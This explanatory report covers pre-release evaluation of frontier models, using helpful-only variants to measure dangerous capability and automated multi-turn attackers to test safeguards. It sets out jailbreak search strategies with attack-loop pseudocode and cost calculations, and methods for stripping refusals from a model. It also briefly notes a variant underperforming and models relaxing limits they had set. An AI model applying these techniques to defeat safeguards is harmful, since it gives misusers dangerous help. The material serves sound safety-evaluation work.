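# Testing frontier AI models before release with non-refusing versions and automated multi-turn attackers

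## The two questions asked before a model is released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers test these models for danger before releasing them, and much of this testing concerns whether somebody could misuse the model to make a weapon, break into a computer network or run a propaganda campaign. Developers ask two questions about misuse. The capability question is how much the model could help such a person if it never refused. The safeguard question is whether that person could get the public version of the model to help.

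Developers answer the capability question with a helpful-only variant, a version of the model trained to comply with every request. For the safeguard question, they rely on red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. People did most of the attacking in early work, but increasingly another AI model does it, holding a whole conversation with the target and changing its approach based on the answers.

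### Where refusals come from

Every chat assistant starts as a base model, a large neural network that its developer has trained to predict how a text continues. A base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, even when that text is a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in its base model GPT-3. People compared the model's outputs with one another, and OpenAI used their preferences as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The resulting model, InstructGPT, has the same architecture as GPT-3 but follows instructions more reliably. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

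RLHF makes a model do more of what its judges like, and leaves open what they ought to like. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave an answer that stuck: an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Refusals enter with the last of these, since an assistant that somebody asks for help with building a bomb "should politely refuse". The team, at the AI developer Anthropic, expected helpfulness to the user to clash with harmlessness to everyone else. They also tried a very cheap intervention, which was to put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in front of the model as a pattern to follow. None of the 14 contained a refusal of a dangerous request, and the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. (So some reluctance may come with the role of a polite assistant, and leaving out the training that teaches refusal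 need not remove every refusal.)

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then taught refusal directly. They collected separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary writing and question-answering and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse of two. The team used these choices to train preference models, which score replies as the human judges would, and used the scores as the reward for training the assistant. A preference model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other, while one trained on a mixture could judge both.

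Because the two sets were separate, the team could leave out the harmlessness set and train a helpful-only model. Crowdworkers found these models "far easier to red-team" than the ones with both kinds of training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), later work by the same group, started with purely helpful assistants and aimed to make them harmless. Researchers therefore used helpful-only models as experimental controls and as a step in building harmless ones before anyone needed them to measure danger.

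Bai and colleagues also compared their trained assistants with the raw models on standard language benchmarks. Small models got worse with RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did as well as before or better. The benchmarks contained nothing about weapons, so this is only indirect evidence, but it fits the assumption behind the capability question that harmlessness training changes which requests a model refuses and leaves most of its knowledge in place. If that assumption is right, a refusal from the finished model doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

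### What stands outside the model

Harmlessness training is one of several safeguards, and the others are applied outside the model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers also monitor use and limit who gets access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that differ almost entirely in these layers. Both are the same trained network, with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has classifiers for high-risk biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has some of these classifiers relaxed and is available only to people and organisations vetted by Anthropic. On most interfaces, when a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers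 instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 already did, although the underlying network is far more capable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newer pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works in much the same way. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it maintains that the protection is equally robust.

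Even a system prompt can change a result substantially. Anthropic ran simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm and measured the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 did so in 60% of conversations (±14 points) when accessed directly with no system prompt, and in 94% (±7 points) on Anthropic's consumer chat service with the system prompt in place.

A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which layers of protection were present, and the terms used to describe them can mislead. Anthropic at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards". Yet the same model, with no system prompt or production filters, still gave a harmless response to 94.67% of single harmful requests because its harmlessness training was intact. This is a safeguards-off configuration, meaning the normally trained model without its external filters. It can still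 refuse, which a helpful-only variant is not supposed to do. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its tests of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) measure "one layer" of the protection. It ran those tests without the classifiers it uses in production.

Both of these documents are system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model to describe their tests and the results. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training and test several of them, so a system card rarely covers only a single version of the model. Anthropic reports on the final snapshot by default, but some of its biology results come from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, and its outside testers may receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

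### How the answers combine

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

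With a threshold in hand, the two answers combine as follows.

| Outcome of the tests | What it supports | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The helpful-only variant cannot do the harmful task | Release without special protection against that harm | Testers got the variant's best work out of it, and the released model is no more able than the variant |
| The variant can do the task, and attackers cannot get it from the protected model | Release with those safeguards in place | The test attackers were as skilled and persistent as the real ones will be, and users will meet the same safeguards |
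| The variant can do the task, and attackers do get it from the protected model | Delay, restricted access, or repair and another round of attacks | What the attackers obtained would be of real use to a criminal |

The fourth combination is an incapable model whose safeguards fail. Jailbreaking such a model may embarrass the developer, but it gives nothing useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

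Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons comes closest to the incapable case. Its CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Experts worked through weapons scenarios with Mythos 5.1, mostly in its helpful-only form, and scored the help they got from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, and no expert gave the score that denotes a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 but still restricted access to advanced biology, so it did not rely fully on that conclusion. The threshold is also not sharply defined. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's card, thezvi agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked Anthropic to specify what higher number would have counted as reaching it. These results all depend on elicitation,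 the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, because too little effort can make a capable model score as low as an incapable one.

The middle row now matters most. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. It does this as a precaution, without claiming to be certain, and uses classifiers, access controls and other measures to keep the risk low. It says it may spend less time on whether a model has reached the threshold when such measures are already in place. OpenAI went further in September 2026 when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model despite finding a dangerous capability, which shifted the argument to the safeguards.

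Whether a model's safeguards hold depends on how many times they are attacked. OpenAI's multi-turn test, in which later messages depend on earlier answers, gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Suppose each attempt has an independent probability *p* of working. The model then withstands all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that probability is 99% for one attempt but only about 37% for a hundred. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how persistent the testers expect real attackers to be.

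A developer that does not trust its safeguards enough for a public release can still release the model to selected users. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class, to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure.

The scheme was clearly designed for harms such as weapons and hacking, where expertise is scarce and testers need to find out whether the model has it. It fits some other harms less well. Language models are already known to be able to encourage a suicidal person or write in the voice of an extremist, so testers don't need a helpful-only variant to check, and only the safeguard question remains.

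### One kind of model, two jobs

Developers use helpful-only models both as test subjects and as attackers. In the biology tests, Anthropic measured the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 because the ordinary model's refusals would have understated its abilities. In a cybersecurity test of Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic prompted a helpful-only model to act as a human red-teamer and try to get help with cyberattacks from the protected model.

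A non-refusing variant used to measure a model's abilities must be as capable as the released model, or its score won't show what the released model can do. The attacker can be a different model, as long as it attacks well and doesn't refuse the task. A variant weaker than the released model leads testers to underestimate the danger, and a weak attacker leads them to overestimate the protection, so both make the release look safer than it is.

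### The first large attacks, by people and by machine

Two projects of 2022 set the pattern for attacking language models at scale. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, used people. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it the format;
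- the same model with 14 sample conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a rejection-sampling model, which drafted sixteen replies and showed only the two that a preference model scored as least harmful;
- a model with RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

None of the four types was a helpful-only model, and the workers did not know which type they were talking to. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. After each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

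Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. Rejection sampling produced the models that were hardest to attack at every size, though they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Prompting a model with sample conversations had looked like an effective safety measure on fixed sets of test questions, but the prompted models were not significantly harder to break than the plain ones when people could adapt their attacks to the model's replies. These numbers need some care because 17,739 of the attacks went to the largest prompted model, which the team targeted to collect training data, and about 50 workers produced some 80% of the whole collection.

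Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had automated the attacker a few months earlier in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote test questions, the target answered them, and a classifier decided which answers counted as failures. The attacker and target both ran on Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, so the attacker had no trained refusals to remove. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew offensive replies, which produced 18,444 failures without anyone having to write the questions. When the team used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to provoke such replies, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but its questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible".

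Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to human testers. In their comparison, 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, while at most 19% of the machine-written questions were, which suggested to them that people and machines were finding different failures. They wrote that if no test question draws a harmful answer, that is evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases", and a biased attacker or a poor grader can leave whole kinds of failure outside that distribution.

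## The case for testing a version that does not refuse

When an attack on a protected model fails, the developer can't tell whether the model was unable to help or was able to but refused. For this reason, some people argue for testing helpful-only variants. They think a developer should judge risk by what a model can do, because refusal is a trained behavior that somebody else may be able to remove.

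### Why a refusal is weak evidence

Suppose a model would complete a dangerous task on a fraction *c* of attempts if it always tried, and that it refuses a fraction *r* of them. If refusals are as common on the attempts that would have worked as on the ones that wouldn't, testers will see a success rate of

*s* = (1 − *r*) × *c*

With *c* at 80% and *r* at 90%, *s* is 8%. A model that never refuses but is bad at the task can also score 8%. A tester who knew *r* could correct for refusals, but only if they were spread evenly. They probably aren't, since the model is most likely to refuse the steps that are most useful to a criminal. If the model refuses every time, no correction is possible.

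Refusal rates this high occur even without classifiers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its coding tool Claude Code with 61 malicious requests, such as requests for malware, and repeated each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It refused 85.71% of the time on 112 harmful computer-use tasks, including surveillance and the distribution of harmful content. Anthropic ran both tests without its additional production safeguards, so the refusals came from the model itself, and switching off the classifiers would not have been enough to reveal what it could do.

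A hidden ability matters only if somebody can use it, and supporters of the method point to two ways this could happen. Somebody might find a jailbreak, or they might steal the weights and run the model on their own computers, where there is no classifier, monitoring or account to suspend, and where they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Anthropic takes precautions against both. For models it treats as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, these include a bug bounty programme, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. With these in place, Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk low "but still not negligible".

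Developers also change safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity to apply for Mythos, the less restricted of the two. Help Net Security reports that large customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without the vetting for cybersecurity users. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Testers have to repeat a test of the protected product after each such change, whereas a test of the underlying model applies to every product Anthropic builds on it.

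The wording of the thresholds also supports testing a version that does not refuse. Under Anthropic's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it "has the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Because this definition is about ability, a developer that tested only a refusing model would not be measuring what its own policy defines.

However, a developer that looked only at the helpful-only variant might never release a very good biology assistant, because without refusals it would probably be of some use to a weapon-maker. In practice, developers use the variant's result to decide how much protection a model needs, and then test the protection separately.

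### From the variant to the released model

The most reassuring result is a helpful-only variant that tries a dangerous task and fails. To conclude that the released model is safe in this respect, a developer needs a chain of comparisons:

variant's test score ≈ variant's full ability ≥ released model's full ability ≥ what any user can get from the released model

If all of these premises are true and the test score is below the threshold, then the help that any user could get is also below the threshold, even for a user who defeats every safeguard. Any of the premises could be false.

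The approximate equality at the start depends on elicitation. For its biology exercises, Anthropic gave participants a variant with web search, research tools and extended thinking, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers. The participants' skill also mattered. When some of Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent, they found they had to draw on their expertise to frame questions that produced useful answers, and their plans were still only marginally feasible. A less knowledgeable group would presumably have got less out of the same model, and the low score would have reflected the group's skill as much as the model's capability.

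The argument also requires the variant to be at least as capable as the released model. Anthropic's biology testers mostly used a helpful-only snapshot from earlier in training, which the company calls representative. If the model gained relevant ability after that snapshot, the snapshot's failure doesn't show that the final model would fail too. Anthropic also noticed that the variant occasionally refused or underperformed, though it doubts that this changed its conclusions. When the tested version is stronger than the released one, its failure is more informative, because the weaker model should fail too. According to thezvi, the research organisation METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one.

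The last link in the argument, that nobody can get more out of a model than its full ability, holds only if "full ability" includes what users can add. Users may have better tools, a second model, or expertise that the testers lacked, and a thief with the weights could train the model further on specialist material. Ability with those additions is harder to measure and will change after release as tools improve.

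The chain also rests on the assumption that the test tasks resemble the real harm. One of Anthropic's automated tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and even the lower of the test's two concern levels requires all ten. But Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and pass designs that wouldn't, and it plans to retire the test. A low score on a test like this is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

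If the non-refusing version succeeds at a task, the developer learns that the model has the ability, but not whether a member of the public could get the released model to use it.

### How developers make a model that doesn't refuse

The oldest way to make a non-refusing version is to leave out harmlessness training, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022 when they trained assistants on human judgments of helpfulness alone. This gives a clean comparison, but the developer has to branch off from the main training run before harmlessness training begins. The developer then has to teach the branch everything else the main model learns, or the two will increasingly differ in other ways.

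A developer can also train the finished model to comply, either by showing it examples of harmful requests with cooperative answers or by rewarding cooperation. This variant keeps nearly all of the released model's knowledge, but the additional training may disturb other abilities or teach the model to sound cooperative without performing as well as it can.

The remaining method is to suppress refusal inside the network. Researchers compare the network's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, look for a pattern associated with refusing, and suppress that pattern. This takes little or no retraining and leaves most of the network unchanged. But the pattern may not account for every refusal, and suppressing it may affect other behaviour.

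Anyone with a copy of the weights can use the last two routes, so a developer who tests a model using these routes is also imitating what a thief might do. If the developer releases the weights publicly, anyone can use these routes without stealing the weights.

The meaning of "helpful-only" varies somewhat even within a single company. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes such a version as having no safeguards, elsewhere as having its "harmlessness safeguards removed", and, for a test of political manipulation, as having "reduced harmlessness training". A version whose harmlessness training was only reduced may still hold back on part of a task, and then its score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

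### The safety gap

One way to express how much depends on the safeguards is the safety gap, which is a model's performance on harmful tasks without its safeguards minus its performance with them:

safety gap = harmful performance without safeguards − harmful performance with safeguards

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, measured this gap on models including Llama 3, a family that Meta released in 2024 with freely downloadable weights, and found that it widened as the models got larger. This is probably because larger models contain more information about dangerous subjects, while refusals hold down the scores of the intact versions. In a hypothetical example, a small model might score 30% without safeguards and 10% with them, and a large one 70% and 10%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 60, but tests of only the intact versions would show no difference between the two models.

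If that trend holds generally, tests of refusing models become more misleading as models improve, which is a strong reason to test a version that doesn't refuse. However, Llama 3 is far behind the models of 2026, and a pattern within one generation of open models doesn't show that the same thing happens in closed models with newer kinds of training.

The two scores are worth reporting separately because the gap between them can be close to zero either when a model is useless for harm even without safeguards or when a capable model's safeguards do nothing. The gap measures how much harmful performance would return if the safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail.

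### One test across several releases

A test of political manipulation shows what a developer would miss without a helpful-only variant. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of the test, traces it to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could run a deceptive social media campaign by itself, which is harder than writing individual posts. It revised the method for Claude Opus 5 in July and used the revised method again for Mythos 5.1 in September.

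The test has the model run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, with tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking how posts perform. The simulation also creates obstacles like those on real platforms, such as account bans and posting limits, so the model has to adapt to keep the campaign going. In one scenario, it tries to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate by faking grassroots opinion. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups within a country and writes emotional messages to inflame them.

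Each scenario has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of invented personas, the platforms involved and the length of the campaign. Anthropic runs each level of both scenarios eight times, for a total of 48 runs per model. Each run can earn up to 32 points for carrying out the campaign, and the reported figure is the median score of the eight runs at the hardest level.

Anthropic's policy sets two tiers for this danger. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive operations end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust by itself, and to change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

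| Helpful-only variant of | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July, Anthropic judged that the helpful-only Opus 5 "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Less than six weeks later, it placed the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 within the range associated with Tier 2.

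Despite those different verdicts, Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points higher than Opus 5 on the polarisation scenario. On voter suppression the difference was 6 points. Anthropic gives no numerical boundary for the Tier 2 range, so a reader can't tell how far Opus 5 was from it, or whether a difference of 2.5 points between two medians of eight runs means much. The judgment may rest on more than the total score.

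Anthropic called the result for Mythos 5.1 inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test appears saturated, meaning that the model scores at or near the maximum the simulation can measure (its two medians are 92% and 89% of the maximum). Second, Claude models played the social media users, and Tier 2 depends partly on things that only people can experience, such as coming to trust somebody or holding on to a changed belief.

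Both reasons seem right, but they support different conclusions. Saturation doesn't suggest that the model is below the threshold, since a model far above it would also score near the maximum. The real reason for doubt is that the users are simulated. A campaign that persuades copies of Claude might not persuade human voters, or might work better on them. So the test gives fairly good evidence that the model can handle the operational half of Tier 2 in a simulation, with its accounts, obstacles and weeks of activity, but very little evidence about the interpersonal half. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test and strengthening its safeguards in the meantime.

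The fully trained versions of these models refused to take part in either scenario. If Anthropic had tested only those versions, every release would have looked equally harmless, and Anthropic would not have seen the rise from 18.5 to 29.5.

### Choosing a version for biology and for cybersecurity

Testers can measure an ability that refusals hide either by removing the refusals or by choosing a task that needs the same skill and that the ordinary model does not refuse. Anthropic uses both methods, and the choice seems to depend on how often refusals would distort the result.

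| Test | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert exercises on biological and chemical weapons, Mythos 5.1 | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot | No expert rated the model a world-leading specialist |
| Automated virology tests for CB-1, Mythos 5.1 | Several scores from the earlier helpful-only snapshot | Above Anthropic's marks for notable capability |
| Automated sequence-design tests for CB-2, Mythos 5.1 | The final model | Part of the evidence that the model falls short of CB-2 |
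| Malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 | Safeguards-off configuration | Refused 90.3% of the time |
| Rediscovery of published software flaws, Opus 5.5 | Safeguards disabled | Found 81.3% |

In biology, refusals interfered with the exercises with experts, the trials measuring how much the model helps people, and the automated tests for CB-1, so Anthropic took several of the scores from the helpful-only snapshot. (An earlier summary in the system card contradicts this, stating that all of these tests ran on the final snapshot.) Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold for notable capability. On a set of virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1.

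The automated tests for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, ran on the final model. Anthropic developed them with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model designs RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. In the other, the model predicts whether altered virus shells will package properly, which matters in gene therapy. These tasks look like ordinary research, which is presumably why a model with its refusals intact could do them.

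Expert ratings are uncertain whichever version the experts use. Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0, the score for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. When ratings differ this much, the choice of experts could affect the result as much as the choice of model.

Anthropic and Frontier Design Group also ran an exercise with a harmless goal, to see whether a model can stand in for scarce expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and the other three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist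 team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise.

That bears directly on CB-2, which is about replacing rare specialists, and it is more worrying than the low ratings from the weapons exercises. It doesn't show that the same would happen with a weapon, where the work is different and the expertise may be harder to replace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because of other weaknesses, including few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

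Anthropic reported a similar exercise for Mythos 5.2, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. In the main results, as quoted by thezvi, 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Even so, no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi accepts that such a modest improvement probably didn't take the model past the threshold, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

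Cybersecurity differs because much of the work is the same for attackers and defenders. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and a model trained to be helpful will usually assist. In the coding test where Mythos 5.1 refused most malicious requests, Anthropic found that it helped with 98.4% of the legitimate and dual-use ones. For such tasks, a safeguards-off configuration may show nearly everything a helpful-only variant would, and testers would not have to worry that the variant differs from the product.

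Anthropic took this approach when it compared models on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Finding a known flaw falls far short of carrying out an attack. Anthropic's Tier 2 for cybersecurity requires a model to conduct whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive methods and persist when defenders respond, and the company maintains that Mythos 5.2 can't do this. The model did complete 341 of 869 tasks in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, and some of the remaining tasks have no solution. thezvi objects, as with CB-2, that Anthropic hasn't specified what result would have changed its mind, but admits that he doesn't know how to set the right threshold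 either.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra also ran without production classifiers, but a refusal counted as a success because the tests were meant to check whether the model would refuse. In a capability test, the same refusal would have left no data on what the model could do.

### What outside testers receive

A developer has an interest in finding its own model safe enough to sell, so the value of these tests depends largely on whether outsiders can repeat them. Anthropic may give external evaluators a version without harmlessness training, and it uses their findings in its release decisions. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release.

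Sharing a non-refusing version is risky because anyone who obtained a leaked copy could get the dangerous help that the safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic has been tightening its security requirements for outside testing. In its description of a test by the security company Gray Swan, it says that external evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on. That setup is right for testing the public product, but it brings back the original problem in a capability test, because the classifiers may block the dangerous requests that the non-refusing version was supposed to answer.

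In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads), the classifiers diverted roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older Opus 4.8. An outside tester using the same setup to measure Fable 5.1's coding ability would have measured Opus 4.8 about half the time.

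## The case for automated attackers that hold a conversation

Once tests of a helpful-only variant have revealed a dangerous ability, somebody has to attack the released version. There are three arguments for automating these attacks: skilled people are too slow and expensive to try enough of them, fixed lists of test prompts become outdated, and some failures appear only several messages into a conversation.

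Automated attacks take far less labor and time than manual ones. Ganguli and colleagues needed 324 crowdworkers to collect about 39,000 attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), from the security firm Dreadnode, describes an AI agent that chose and ran attacks on Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout after a single operator had described the goals in ordinary language. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, with an 85% success rate. The target was a mid-size model from April 2025, so we can infer little about frontier models from that rate. Testing every attack type and kind of harm would take days, which is still fast for one person. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* that manual attacking also exposes people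 to a great deal of toxic text. Their automated attack took 34 seconds and cost about three cents per jailbreak on a small open model.

A fixed list of prompts is even cheaper, and it makes models easy to compare. But once a jailbreak is known, a developer can filter it out or train against it, and the model will pass the test without necessarily being harder to break. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) point out that a recorded conversation also won't fit a new target, because its later messages respond to the old target's replies and the new one will write something else. They therefore propose running an automated attacker afresh against each model.

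Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 show that single-message tests can miss failures that appear in longer conversations. With no system prompt, the model gave a harmless answer to 99.30% of single risky requests about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of simulated conversations. Part of the gap arises because one bad reply fails the whole conversation. But if each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being acceptable, it would take about 73 replies for the rate to fall to 60%, presumably far more than these conversations contained. The two tests also use different prompts and grading rules, so the comparison is rough. In transcripts from several kinds of harm, Anthropic's reviewers saw a plausible cause that single-message tests can't detect: the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

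Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta (2024) add in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* that ordinary people attack chatbots through conversation. When refused, most users try something else in the same chat rather than spend hours perfecting one prompt. The team wants automation to cover the known kinds of failure at scale so that human testers can look for new ones.

### The attack loop

Nearly all of these systems have an attacker, a target and a grader, which is the model, program or person that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. A test goes through these steps:

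1. The tester gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining working malware of a certain kind.
2. The attacker writes a message.
3. The target answers it, or a classifier blocks the exchange.
4. The grader decides whether the answer achieves the goal.
5. If it doesn't, the attacker uses the answer, and often the grader's score, to revise its approach.
6. The loop repeats until the attacker succeeds or reaches a limit.

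In pseudocode:

```
attack(goal, max_calls):
    conversation = empty        # what the target sees
    notes = [goal]              # what only the attacker sees

    repeat max_calls times:
        message = attacker(notes, conversation)
        answer  = target(conversation + message)
        verdict = grader(goal, message, answer)

        if verdict is "goal achieved":
            return conversation + message + answer

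        add message, answer and verdict to notes
        conversation = continue it, go back, or start again

    return "nothing found within max_calls"
```

Keeping two records lets the attacker plan without the target seeing the plan. In GOAT, Pavlova and colleagues' system, the attacker first writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about its own progress and a strategy for the next step. It then writes the message, which is the only part the target receives.

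Designs differ in when the grader scores the answers. If it scores each one as the conversation proceeds, the attacker can track its progress, but it may also learn to get high scores without obtaining anything harmful. GOAT's grader scores the conversation only after it ends, so the attacker has to gauge its progress from the replies alone.

An automated attacker also needs a way to decide when to stop a conversation. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) observes that earlier attackers either fixed the stopping point in advance or left the decision to a judge inside the loop, and it instead trains the attacker to make the decision itself. Stopping too early misses failures, and stopping too late uses calls that could have gone toward another goal.

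### Spending a fixed number of calls

The last line of the loop, where the attacker continues, goes back or starts again, can matter more than the number of calls. Suppose an attacker has 20 calls and needs five useful answers in a row within one conversation. Each message has a 50% chance of getting a useful answer, and otherwise the target refuses. Once a conversation contains a refusal, the target refuses everything that follows.

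| Strategy | How the attacker spends 20 calls | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | It carries on after a refusal | 3% |
| Restarts | It opens a new conversation after each refusal | 25% |
| Branching with pruning | It tries four versions of each message, keeps one that worked and drops the others | 72% |
| Rewinding | After a refusal, it goes back one message and tries another | 99% |

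The long conversation succeeds only if the first five messages all work, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵. Restarting gives the attacker more chances to get five working messages in a row. With branching, at least one of four versions has to work at each of five steps, for a probability of (1 − (1/2)⁴)⁵. Pruning keeps branching within 20 calls. Without it, the attacker would follow up every version with four more and use all 20 calls on the first two steps (4 + 16). Rewinding does best because it succeeds if any five of the 20 messages work.

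The difference grows when the target refuses more often. To get *k* useful answers, each with probability *p*, an attacker that can rewind needs *k*/*p* calls on average. One that has to start again after each refusal needs

(1 − *p*ᵏ) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*ᵏ)

For *k* = 5 and *p* = 50%, an attacker that can rewind needs 10 calls, while one that can only restart needs 62. If *p* falls to 5%, the first needs 100 calls and the second more than three million. A model could therefore look almost unbreakable in tests with an attacker that can only restart, and still be broken fairly quickly by one that can rewind.

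The example makes three strong assumptions. It assumes that a refusal affects the target's later answers, since otherwise the long conversation would work as well as rewinding. It also assumes that the target will answer a dangerous step if the attacker phrases it the right way, since otherwise no strategy would work. Finally, it assumes that the attacker can recognise a useful answer, which is harder halfway through a conversation than at the end.

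Experiments do show that the shape of the search matters. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built an attacker that branches and prunes, then removed each feature in turn. Against GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading commercial model, they found the following:

| Version of the attacker | Goals achieved | Average calls per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Branching and pruning | 84% | 22.5 |
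| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| No pruning of off-topic messages | 72% | 55.4 |

The version without pruning was worse and more expensive. It could keep only ten candidates per round, and off-topic messages probably displaced some of the promising ones.

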